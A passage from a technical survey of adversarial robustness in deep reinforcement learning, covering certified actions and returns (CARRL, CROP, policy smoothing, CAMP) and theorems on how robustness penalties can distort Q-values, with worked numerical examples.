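|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

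BARPO did better than training against the strongest adversary on both measures in all four tasks, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. Worst-case training is supposed to find the policy with the highest return under attack. On HalfCheetah it found one with a return of 1,079, although a policy with about three times that return existed. Most of its loss of clean return was therefore not necessary for robustness.

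The ordinary PPO objective accounts for some of BARPO's success. When Li and colleagues added it to training against the strongest adversary, the clean return on HalfCheetah rose from 1,412 to 4,997, slightly above BARPO's. But BARPO's lowest return was 193% higher on HalfCheetah, 138% higher on Ant, 19% higher on Hopper and 8% higher on Walker2d. Even without the ordinary objective, BARPO improved on training against the strongest adversary in every task, with clean returns 75% to 156% higher. Adding the objective back to BARPO reduced its lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so some trade-off remains.

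BARPO's agents also fall well short of the model's best policy, which loses nothing under attack. On Hopper, the worst attack removes 64% of the clean return. Gradient training may fail to find a better policy, or perturbations of this size may change the best action in MuJoCo, in which case the model does not apply.

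## Certified actions and certified returns

The returns in the previous section were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate covers all attacks within a budget. An action certificate proves that no such attack changes the agent's action in a given state. A return certificate proves that none pushes the return below a stated number. Methods for certifying classifiers need little modification to certify actions. Certifying the return is harder because the agent's actions determine which states it visits.

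### From one action to a whole episode

If certificates cover 99% of a classifier's test images, an adversary can change at most 1% of the labels, because each image is classified independently. But Schott and colleagues note that perturbations to an agent compound along its trajectory. The agent in the earlier example earns 1 per step until its first mistake and −1 per step from then on, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If certificates cover its action in every state of its clean episode except the first, an adversary can flip the first action and reduce the return from 100 to −100. The other certificates still hold, but they cover states that the agent no longer visits.

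Certified actions fix the return if they cover every state that the agent reaches. In a deterministic environment, an evaluator can easily check this by running one clean episode and computing a certified radius at each step, meaning a perturbation size below which the action cannot change. If the smallest radius exceeds the budget, the adversary cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state as it would without an attack. The same argument applies to every later action, so the attacked episode is identical to the clean one.

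In a random environment, the next episode may pass through different states, which need their own certificates. Zhang and colleagues' certificates for their Freeway agent cover only the test episodes, so they are good statistical evidence about future episodes but not a proof.

### Acting on the lowest possible Q-value

When a classifier's certificate fails, someone can set the photograph aside. An agent still has to act. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe CARRL, a layer on top of an already trained deep Q-network that chooses an action even when the observation might come from states that need different ones. Given an observation $\hat s$, the true state lies somewhere in the ball $B(\hat s)$ around it. Bound propagation gives a number $Q_{\text{low}}(\hat s,a)$ that is no higher than the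 network's value for $a$ anywhere in that ball, and CARRL takes the action with the best such number:

$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a Q_{\text{low}}(\hat s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{low}}(\hat s,a) \le \min_{s\in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a).$$

To get the bound, CARRL replaces each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative with straight lines above and below it. This gives the network a linear lower bound, $w\cdot s + b$, whose minimum over a box extending $\varepsilon_i$ either side of $\hat s_i$ in each input $i$ is $w\cdot\hat s + b - \sum_i \varepsilon_i|w_i|$. Each input has its own $\varepsilon_i$ because a robot may have an exact value for its own size but only a rough estimate of a pedestrian's position.

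Suppose that driving straight on has a value of 0.9 for the pedestrian's observed position but could be worth as little as 0.2 for a nearby one. Turning is worth 0.7 for the observed position and at least 0.6 for nearby ones. An ordinary agent drives on, while CARRL turns because turning has the higher lower bound. If the upper bounds are 0.95 for driving on and 0.8 for turning, the best action in the true state is worth at most 0.95, so turning gives up at most $0.95 - 0.6 = 0.35$. This certificate limits how far CARRL's chosen action can fall short of the best one, whereas a classifier's certificate only establishes that a label stays the same.

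The rule requires outputs that are comparable between states. Everett and colleagues also propose it for policy networks, using the scores that enter the softmax in place of Q-values, but these scores are not comparable between states. Suppose the true state could be X, where two actions score (2, 1), or Y, where they score (0, 3). The actions' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the rule picks action 2. Adding 10 to both scores in Y does not change the policy's action probabilities, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so the rule picks action 1. With Q-values, the same change would mean that Y is worth 10 more, which would be a good reason to choose the action that is better in X.

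Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot chose among 11 headings and received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. The adversary could falsify only the other agent's position. As CARRL allowed for larger perturbations, collisions became rarer, and the reward rose until the allowance reached about 0.1. Above about 0.2 the reward dropped sharply. With an allowance of 2.0 the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even when nobody perturbed its observations. For allowances below 0.1, loose bounds were probably not the main problem, because a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time.

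In cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 with an allowance of 0.1. The attack was a single gradient step designed for an agent that takes the greedy action, so an adversary that knew CARRL's rule might do more damage. Computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.24 for the plain network. In Everett and colleagues' Pong experiment, the adversary could only shift the ball downwards by a few pixels, so CARRL tried every possible ball position instead of using bound propagation.

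CARRL bounds the network's output, and its guarantee depends on the assumption that training has reached $Q^*$. If a network overestimates every value by 100, every lower bound is also 100 too high.

Even with exact Q-values, the bound would not certify the agent's return. In the two-state example, if the adversary can make A look like B, an agent that sees B has to consider both states. Staying is then worth at least 17.2 and going at least 16.2, so CARRL stays. If the agent is in A and the adversary makes it look like B at every step, the agent stays there forever and its return is only 10. The bound of 17.2 is correct for one deception followed by optimal play, but not for repeated deception.

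If the values are correct, a certified bound on the loss from each action also bounds the total loss. The best action here is worth at most 20, so staying loses at most $20 - 17.2 = 2.8$ per step, which adds up to at most $2.8/(1-\gamma) = 28$. This bound is valid but useless, because the agent in A could lose at most 18.

### A certified radius from smoothed Q-values

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted randomized smoothing to deep Q-networks. Their agent averages the network's Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation,

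$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[Q(s+\Delta,a)\right],$$

and takes the action with the highest average. To certify that action, one has to know how far a perturbation can move an average of this kind.

Assume that the network's values always lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1:

$$q_a = \frac{\tilde Q(s,a)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

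Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and an average of $q$, the one that a shift of length $r$ can lower most is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, with the plane at right angles to the shift. The plane lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from the centre of the noise. A shift of length $r$ towards it lowers the average to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma)$. In the same way, the runner-up can rise at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_2) + r/\sigma)$. The order of the two actions is safe until these limits meet, which happens at

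$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right].$$

If the smoothed values are 0.8 and 0.5, the known range is 0 to 1, and $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) = 0.842$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so the radius is $0.05 \times 0.842 = 0.042$. If the evaluator knows only that values lie between 0 and 10, the rescaled values are 0.08 and 0.05. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to them gives −1.405 and −1.645, and the radius falls to $0.05 \times 0.240 = 0.012$. The table gives other cases, all with $\sigma = 0.1$. States C and D are from the earlier sections, and their values are treated here as smoothed values.

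| Output | Highest | Second | Known range | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.042 |
| The same Q-values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 0.012 |
| Q-values, rewards ten times larger | 8 | 5 | 0 to 10 | 0.042 |
| Class probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0.084 |
| Q-values in state C | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0 to 20 | 0.0006 |
| Q-values in state D | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 to 20 | 0.082 |

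Multiplying all rewards by ten does not weaken the certificate if the known range of Q-values grows by the same factor, because the certificate depends on the gap between the top two Q-values as a fraction of that range. A classifier has two advantages here: its probabilities lie between 0 and 1 by definition, and they sum to 1, so a top probability of 0.8 leaves at most 0.2 for the runner-up. Q-values don't have to sum to a fixed total, so the top two can both be high, and often are. A single state with an extreme Q-value also widens the range for every other state.

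State C's radius is less than a hundredth of state D's, but the least harmful change of action in C loses only 0.1 in value. A low share of certified actions may therefore mean that the choice of action hardly matters in many states.

Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a large sample of states and clip the network's outputs to it. Clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimate is wrong, since the clipped values can't leave the range. But too narrow a range makes the agent worse, because different values above the upper limit become equal.

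The averages are also estimates, and Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error for Q-values. With 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence in each bound, the margin is about 1.2% of the range. In state C, the margin on each value is 0.24, but the true gap between the values is only 0.1. Certifying any positive radius there would take about 240,000 copies.

More noise makes the averages steadier but blurs the differences between actions. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods and found that the right amount of noise depends on the game. In Freeway, agents tolerated $\sigma$ up to 1.0, and the certified radii of RADIAL and SA-DQN agents grew with the noise, while those of ordinary agents barely grew. In Pong, a suitable $\sigma$ was only 0.01 to 0.03. RADIAL agents had the largest radii in Freeway, and SA-DQN agents trained with bound propagation had the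 largest in Pong. The radii in Pong rose and fell periodically as the ball moved back and forth.

These radii measure the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation, so they are not comparable with the pixel budgets in earlier sections. Changing each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length $168/255 \approx 0.66$, about eight times the largest radius in the table.

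### Searching every episode that an attack could cause

One way to certify a return is to follow the episode past the steps where the action might change, as Wu and colleagues do for deterministic environments. For each state, they compute a series of radii, one for each further action that becomes possible as the budget grows. With smoothed values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a range of 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the second action becomes possible at 0.042 and the third at 0.084, so a budget of 0.06 allows two actions.

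When an uncertified step has two possible actions, the search follows both. Each leads to a new state, where the algorithm computes new radii and branches again if necessary. Once it has followed every possible episode to the end, the lowest return among them is a guaranteed minimum. The search also covers states that the original certificates missed, because it visits them and certifies the actions there. This can take a lot of computation, since twenty uncertified steps with two possible actions each can produce about a million episodes. Pruning and storing already visited states reduce the work.

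On Freeway, the certified minimum return for several agents equalled their return under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets, so no higher certificate was possible. On Pong, Wu and colleagues obtained non-zero certificates only for small budgets and little noise. Agents with the same return under PGD sometimes had very different certificates.

### Adding noise and certifying the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return without certifying any action. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The adversary has one budget $B$ for the whole episode,

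$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B,$$

and may spend it as it likes, for example on the few frames of Pong in which the ball is close to the paddle.

The proof for classifiers does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the adversary can react to noise it has already seen. On a photograph, the adversary picks one perturbation, which moves the centre of the noise without changing its shape, so the proof compares two Gaussians that differ only in position. In an episode with two steps, where each observation is a single number, the adversary can look at the first noise value and shift the second observation by $B$ only if that value is positive. On a plot of the two noisy observations, the right half of the round cloud of points moves up and the left half stays where it was, so the distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian.

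Kumar and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising, since some fixed outcome of its coin tosses does at least as much harm as the average. They then prove that no adaptive adversary can do more harm, in the worst case over all environments and agents, than one that spends its whole budget on the first number of the first observation. That attack is an ordinary shift of one Gaussian variable, so the classifier's formula applies after all. If the noisy agent achieves some outcome with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget

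$$\Pr(\text{outcome}) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

If an agent wins 95% of its games with noise alone, its guaranteed win rate is 74% at $B = \sigma$, 36% at $B = 2\sigma$ and 9% at $B = 3\sigma$. For a game with scores, the formula applies to each score threshold. If the agent scores at least 1 with probability 0.95 and 2 with probability 0.5, its average score is 1.45, and the certified average at $B = \sigma$ is $0.74 + 0.16 = 0.90$.

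The formula's only input is how often the agent reaches each score in real episodes. It uses no Q-values, so errors in the learned values can't invalidate the certificate, and the method can also cover agents with continuous actions. Kumar and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the true reward, whereas CARRL's applies to the value approximated by the network.

CROP also contains two certificates based on noisy episodes. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per step and $H$ steps, the total length of an attack is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. Wu and colleagues first bound the average return by subtracting

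$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt H,$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 steps, this removes 80% of the entire range. Their second bound concerns percentiles and is much tighter. For the same numbers, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return with noise alone. At 400 steps it is only the 2nd percentile. Wu and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed sequence of perturbations, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile bound for an adversary that reacts.

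Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a one-round version of Pong. They computed each certificate from 10,000 noisy episodes, at 95% confidence. In Pong and cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return was higher than the return undefended agents obtained under attack.

The certificates do not scale to long games. One round of Pong takes around 100 steps, and a full game has many rounds. If the adversary may change every frame by the same amount, its total budget grows with the square root of the game's length, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow.

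Kumar and colleagues construct a case that attains the bound, so improving it requires assumptions about the environment. The outcome in their case depends on one number in the first observation, which is rare in real games. When Kumar and colleagues attacked smoothed agents, the attacks did much less harm than the certificates allowed. They could not determine whether the certificates were too pessimistic for these games or the attacks too weak.

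### Training for a larger certificate

Policy smoothing certifies whatever agent it receives, and the usual preparation is to train a deep Q-network on noisy observations. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the network specifically for a better certificate. They start from a radius for single actions of the same form as CROP's, which grows with the gap between the top two Q-values. Their loss therefore penalises the network when that gap, measured on noisy observations, is below a target $\eta$:

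$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\; \eta - \left[Q(s+\Delta,a_1) - Q(s+\Delta,a_2)\right]\right).$$

Adding this gap term to the temporal-difference loss led to overestimated Q-values, so Wang and colleagues use two networks. A reference network learns Q-values in the usual way. A second network chooses the actions, and is trained to match the reference's softmax probabilities while minimising the gap term. As in RS-DQN, this network no longer has to predict returns. Its loss does not fix the level of its outputs, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

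Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with training on noisy observations alone, and certified both with policy smoothing. CAMP helped most in a version of cartpole where the agent sees five frames at once. It doubled the certified return there at $\sigma = 0.4$ for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did much better in a highway driving simulation. The gains were smaller on Freeway, BankHeist and one-round Pong. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most environments. For example, Pong took 28 hours instead of 13 on one graphics processor.

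The reason CAMP works is less clear. Wang and colleagues call the smallest gap an agent ever shows the most important measure of worst-case robustness, and report it for cartpole over 10,000 games. It was zero for ordinary noisy training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, on a task with returns of up to 200. An adversary could still flip the action in those states with a tiny perturbation. The higher certified returns more likely come from better play under noise in typical states, since the policy-smoothing formula is based on returns under noise.

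Certified returns on Atari also cover far weaker attacks than those that robustly trained agents survive in tests. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the clearest gains were at total budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 in Pong and 0.15 to 0.4 in Freeway. Changing every pixel of a single 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 uses 0.33. The PGD attacks on SA-DQN and RADIAL did this throughout whole games, and just 100 frames of it uses 3.3. At the larger of CAMP's two noise levels on Atari, $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 33 standard deviations, and the certified probability of any outcome is practically zero.

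### Certificates for cautious objectives

An average return can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad episodes more weight. For a return $R$ it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

With $\beta = -0.6$, a guaranteed return of 5 scores 5, while an even chance of 0 or 10 scores about 1.15. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the average return.

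Li, Panda and Xiang's method extends ReCePS, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The method bounds how far an attack can shift the probabilities of whole episodes, then finds the worst distribution within that bound by solving a convex problem with two unknowns. The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by saying that the first perturbation affects everything after it, but this argument is weak because later perturbations might do more harm. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues appears to make the assumption unnecessary, because it bounds the probability of every event under an adaptive attack, and the two distance measures that Li, Panda and Xiang use depend only on such probabilities.

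They trained agents with different degrees of caution and compared their certificates on cartpole, Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and a machine that wears out. In all three, moderately cautious training gave higher certified values than ordinary training, even when the certificate concerned the plain average. Too much caution lowered them again. In Lunar Lander, the certified values rose as the training $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

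The machine example shows why caution can help. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine is completely worn out. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change its decision. If it is too cautious, it pays for repairs it doesn't need.

The advantage was clearest at large budgets, where the certificates are least informative. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.05, and the budget $\varepsilon$ went up to 1. For one of the two norms, the method allows the probability of any event to change by at most $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, which is 0.68 at a budget of 0.1 and above 0.999 at 0.35. Beyond that, the certificate reflects little more than the agent's worst return under noise, which caution improves.

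### The cost in clean return

Smoothing certificates apply to an agent that acts under noise or averages over it, and such an agent usually earns less than the original. Wang and colleagues describe the certified return as significantly lower than the same agent's return without noise. CAMP's extra loss term does not cause this drop. When trained and tested without noise, CAMP scored 200.0 on single-frame cartpole (199.9 with ordinary training), 195.8 on the five-frame version (199.5), and 4.0 on Freeway, the same as ordinary training. However, these scores were measured without the noise that the certificate requires.

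*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) measures both certified radii and actual success. Four agents share a small grid, and each has 64 steps to reach its own goal. A policy network trained with PPO chooses their actions, so Ahmed could use the classifier's radius directly. One of the training methods adds a term that enlarges this radius. The table shows the share of agents that reached their goals, and its last column gives the lowest share over 21 attack settings.

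| Training | Average certified radius | Clean success | Lowest success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.088 | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial training, then the radius term on the agents' own episodes | 0.141 | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| The radius term on episodes recorded from an adversarially trained agent | 0.207 | 57.5% | 0.8% |

The agents with the largest certified radius performed worst, both with and without an attack. Ahmed attributes this to their having learned from another agent's episodes. Once they acted for themselves, they reached states that those episodes didn't contain, where an action that stayed the same under perturbation was often wrong. Image classifiers rarely face this problem, because their predictions don't determine which image comes next.

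The certificates in the table apply only to smoothed versions of the agents. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ cut clean success to about 65% for every training method, a loss of about 30 percentage points for the best agents. Ahmed considers this impractical and recommends running the agents without smoothing, in which case their success under attack is measured in tests but not certified.

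## Why a robustness penalty can push Q-values off their true values

Robust training and certification often reduce an agent's return. If the agent acts on Q-values, those values may also stop predicting its return, even while the return stays high. In 2026 Korkmaz proved two theorems about how this can happen. Theorem 3.3 concerns robustness itself and shows that, in a linear model, correct Q-values can rule out greedy-action invariance. Theorem 3.7 shows that the SA-DQN penalty can favour wrong Q-values over correct ones. Korkmaz treats both results as parts of one fundamental trade-off, but they rest on different premises and have different weaknesses.

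### Two states and a straight line

Theorem 3.3 assumes two actions and two states that are distance 1 apart. One of the optimal values depends on the perturbation budget ε. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the optimal values are as follows.

| State | $Q^*$ of action 1 | $Q^*$ of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0.005 (in general $\varepsilon/10$) | 0 |
| $s_2$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The model's Q-values are linear in the observation. Along the line from $s_1$ to $s_2$, each action's value therefore follows a straight line too, and its two endpoints determine it completely. If the model is correct in both states, then at distance $\xi$ from $s_1$ its values must be

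$$Q(\xi,a_1) = \frac{\varepsilon}{10} + \left(0.8 - \frac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)\xi, \qquad Q(\xi,a_2) = \xi.$$

The two actions' values are equal at $\xi = \varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is always less than ε. With a budget of 0.05, this happens at a distance of about 0.024. An adversary that uses the whole budget shows the agent an observation where action 1 has a value of 0.045 and action 2 has a value of 0.050, so the agent switches to action 2. No linear function with the correct values in both states can prevent this.

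Korkmaz then gives a linear function that does prevent it. It assigns 0.8 and 0.7 to the two actions in $s_1$ and keeps the correct values in $s_2$. Between $s_1$ and $s_2$, the value of action 1 stays at 0.8 while that of action 2 rises from 0.7 to 1.0, so the two values cross a third of the way along, far outside the budget. The greedy action is correct in both states, but the value of action 1 in $s_1$ is 160 times too high.

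That factor comes from the choice of function. Invariance at this budget only requires a gap of slightly more than 0.0105 in $s_1$, where the true gap is 0.005. Values of 0.008 and −0.003 would do, since the lines then cross at 0.052. So would leaving action 1 at its correct value and lowering action 2 to −0.006, which overestimates nothing. The theorem proves that a linear model must accept some error here, but an error of 0.003 per value is enough. (The flip that it prevents costs 0.005.)

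### What the linear model rules out

Linearity does most of the work in this proof. The adversary can move an observation by 0.05, and the states are 1 apart, which leaves a stretch of 0.9 between the two balls. A function that stays flat inside each ball and changes only in between can match $Q^*$ in both states and keep the greedy action fixed. Two ReLU units are enough to build one:

$$Q(\xi,a) = Q^*(s_1,a) + \frac{Q^*(s_2,a) - Q^*(s_1,a)}{0.9}\Big[\text{ReLU}(\xi - 0.05) - \text{ReLU}(\xi - 0.95)\Big].$$

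The value of action 2 now rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.9 instead of 1, so its maximum slope is only 11% greater than that of the linear function.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result for classifiers in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and also robust to perturbations of size $r$. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest example is closest to the image. A photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from the dogs, and a perturbation of size $r$ changes either distance by at most $r$. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031.

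The argument carries over to Q-values if states with different best actions are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A function that gives every observation the Q-values of the nearest real state would then match $Q^*$ exactly, and no perturbation within the budget could change its greedy action. Such separation is plausible for Atari games, because moving an object by one pixel usually changes some part of the screen by far more than two brightness levels, but not for MuJoCo, where states vary continuously. Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Korkmaz, and their alignment result depends on a very similar condition.

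Still, the linear premise isn't arbitrary. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the near-linear behaviour of real networks, and a network that could be flat around every state won't necessarily learn to be. Yang and colleagues found that the robust classifiers of the time fell well short of what their theorem allows, with large differences between training and test accuracy. They blamed the training methods, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the difference. Theorem 3.3 therefore shows that a model too rigid to flatten out around its states must give up some accuracy to become invariant. It leaves open whether deep Q-networks are that rigid in practice. (A deep network is linear in the features of its last hidden layer, but the adversary perturbs pixels, and the features need not follow a straight line when the pixels do.)

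### A lower loss for wrong values

In Theorem 3.7, Korkmaz adds a version of the SA-DQN penalty to the temporal-difference training loss, with a weight of 1 and without the floor $-c$. Without the floor, the penalty keeps getting more negative as the greedy action's Q-value rises further above that of the next-best action.

The environment has two states and three actions, and every action moves the agent to the other state. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. In $s_1$, action 1 earns 0.1 and action 2 earns −0.8. In $s_2$, these two rewards are swapped. Action 3 earns −0.785 in both states. An optimal agent earns 0.1 at every step, so its return is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. If the agent takes one wrong action and then acts optimally, its return is $-0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1$ when the wrong action is action 1 or 2, and $-0.785 + 0.9 = 0.115$ when it is action 3. Korkmaz calls these two values $\eta$ and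 $\delta$, respectively.

Korkmaz sets each observation equal to the state's three optimal Q-values, which are (1, 0.1, 0.115) in $s_1$ and (0.1, 1, 0.115) in $s_2$. The model computes each action's value as a weighted sum of these three numbers. The correct parameters, $\theta^*$, give the action's own number a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The alternative parameters, $\theta$, multiply the values of actions 1 and 2 by $1+\lambda$ and that of action 3 by $1-\lambda$. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and a perturbation budget of 0.1 in the Euclidean norm.

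| Parameters | Values in $s_1$ | Temporal-difference loss | Penalty over both states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 0.1, 0.115 | 0 | −1.487 | −1.487 |
| Distorted | 1.1, 0.11, 0.1035 | 0.0056 | −1.669 | −1.663 |

The distorted parameters have the lower total loss, even though they make the best action's Q-value 10% too high and rank the other two actions in the wrong order. The agent behaves the same way with either set of parameters, because the greedy action does not change.

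With the correct parameters, action 3 is the closest rival to action 1 in $s_1$, 0.885 below it. The worst perturbation lowers the first number of the observation and raises the third, each by $0.1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.071$. This shrinks the difference to 0.744, so the penalty over the two states is −1.487. With the distorted parameters, the closest rival is action 2, 0.99 below action 1. Perturbations affect this difference 10% more than the earlier one and shrink it to 0.834.

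The temporal-difference errors in $s_1$ are −0.01, 0.08 and 0.1015 for the three actions, and $s_2$ has the same three in a different order. Their mean square is 0.0056. The greedy action's error is only −0.01 because its target has risen too: the next state's best value is also 1.1, so the target is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1.1 = 1.09$. As with the constant shift discussed earlier, bootstrapping means that the temporal-difference error reflects only a small part of an error that all the best values share.

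### A linear gain against a quadratic cost

The correct values minimise the temporal-difference loss, so a small step away from them raises it only in proportion to the square of the step, which is $0.56\lambda^2$ in this example. The correct values do not minimise the penalty, which falls by about $2.23\lambda$ at first, then more slowly once action 2 becomes the closest rival. The fall in the penalty is 32 times the rise in the temporal-difference loss at $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 400 times at $\lambda = 0.01$. However small the slope of the penalty, some small distortion of the Q-values always lowers the total loss.

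The same thing happens in ordinary regression, where a penalty on large weights pulls the estimates away from the best fit.

Unlike Theorem 3.3, this mechanism doesn't depend on a linear model. Suppose a flexible network has the correct Q-values, and perturbing a state doesn't change them. The penalty in $s_1$ is then −0.885, and raising the Q-value of action 1 would lower the penalty further.

The swap of the losing actions depends more on the linear model. Action 2 has one set of weights for both states. Scaling them up widens the margin in $s_2$, where action 2 is best, but also raises the action's value in $s_1$ from 0.1 to 0.11. Action 3 is never the best action, so lowering its value never increases the penalty. The two actions change places once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.07. Networks that share weights between states could similarly rank reasonable second choices below actions that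 are best in other states.

In the full proof, in the *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz shows that the distorted parameters raise the rest of the loss by at most $4\lambda^2$ and claims that they lower the penalty by more than $\lambda$. The second bound requires ε to be below about 0.35, but the theorem's set-up allows values up to 0.71. This is easy to repair because the penalty always falls by more than $2\lambda(1-\varepsilon\sqrt2)$, so a smaller $\lambda$ works for larger ε, with $\eta$ and $\delta$ close enough together for the swap to occur. Korkmaz also defines the penalty with a limit on each coordinate but uses the Euclidean norm in the proof. In the example above, a limit of 0.1 on each of the three numbers would give penalties of −1.37 and −1.54, so the distorted parameters would still give the lower total loss.

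A more serious problem is that Korkmaz interprets the theorem as evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict, even though the correct parameters $\theta^*$ give both. With $\theta^*$, no perturbation shorter than 0.63 can change the agent's action, and the budget is 0.1. Distorting the Q-values only widens a margin that is already large enough. Theorem 3.7 is good evidence against a penalty that keeps falling after the agent has become invariant to perturbations within the budget.

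### With the floor and the weight that SA-DQN uses

The actual SA-DQN penalty cannot fall below $-c$ per state. If $c$ is at or below about 0.744, the correct and the distorted parameters both reach this floor, so they differ only in temporal-difference loss, which is lower for the correct values. Above that, the distorted parameters get a lower penalty, but this outweighs their higher temporal-difference loss only once $c$ exceeds 0.746. Zhang and colleagues call for a small $c$, and on a natural reading of "small" the example doesn't apply to their method. It applies in full with $c = 1$, the value used in the earlier illustration of their penalty.

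The weight $\kappa$ matters as well, and the guide to Zhang and colleagues' code, *SA DQN*, describes it as generally the only parameter that needs tuning. At $\kappa = 0.02$, the highest of their three settings, the penalty's fall of 0.182 counts for only 0.0036, less than the cost of 0.0056. The distortion pays only if $\kappa$ is above about 0.031. (SA-DQN averages the penalty over states instead of adding it up, and its Huber loss halves small squared errors. Both sides of the comparison shrink by half, so the threshold stays the same.)

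A low weight reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Among parameters of this form, and without a floor, the total loss at $\kappa = 0.02$ is lowest at $\lambda \approx 0.04$, where the best value is 4% too high and the losing actions keep their order. At the theorem's weight of 1, the loss is lowest at $\lambda \approx 1.35$, where the best value is 2.35 instead of 1.

A floor also doesn't help much when the action gap is small. For example, in the same environment, the optimal values in $s_1$ could be 1, 0.94 and 0.95, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 0.01 and a floor at $c = 0.1$.

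| Parameters | Values in $s_1$ | Temporal-difference loss | Penalty over both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 0.94, 0.95 | 0 | −0.072 |
| Distorted, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.01, 0.9494, 0.9405 | 0.00013 | −0.093 |

The penalty can fall to −0.2 before it reaches the floor, so the floor has no effect here. The penalty falls by 0.021, or 0.0004 after weighting by $\kappa = 0.02$, which is still about three times what the distortion adds to the rest of the loss. The best action's value is again too high and the losing actions have again swapped ranks, though the errors are only about 1%. A case like this exists for any positive $c$ and $\kappa$ if the gaps are small enough. The floor removes the incentive to distort Q-values only in states whose true margin under attack is already at least $c$, so the incentive remains in near-ties.

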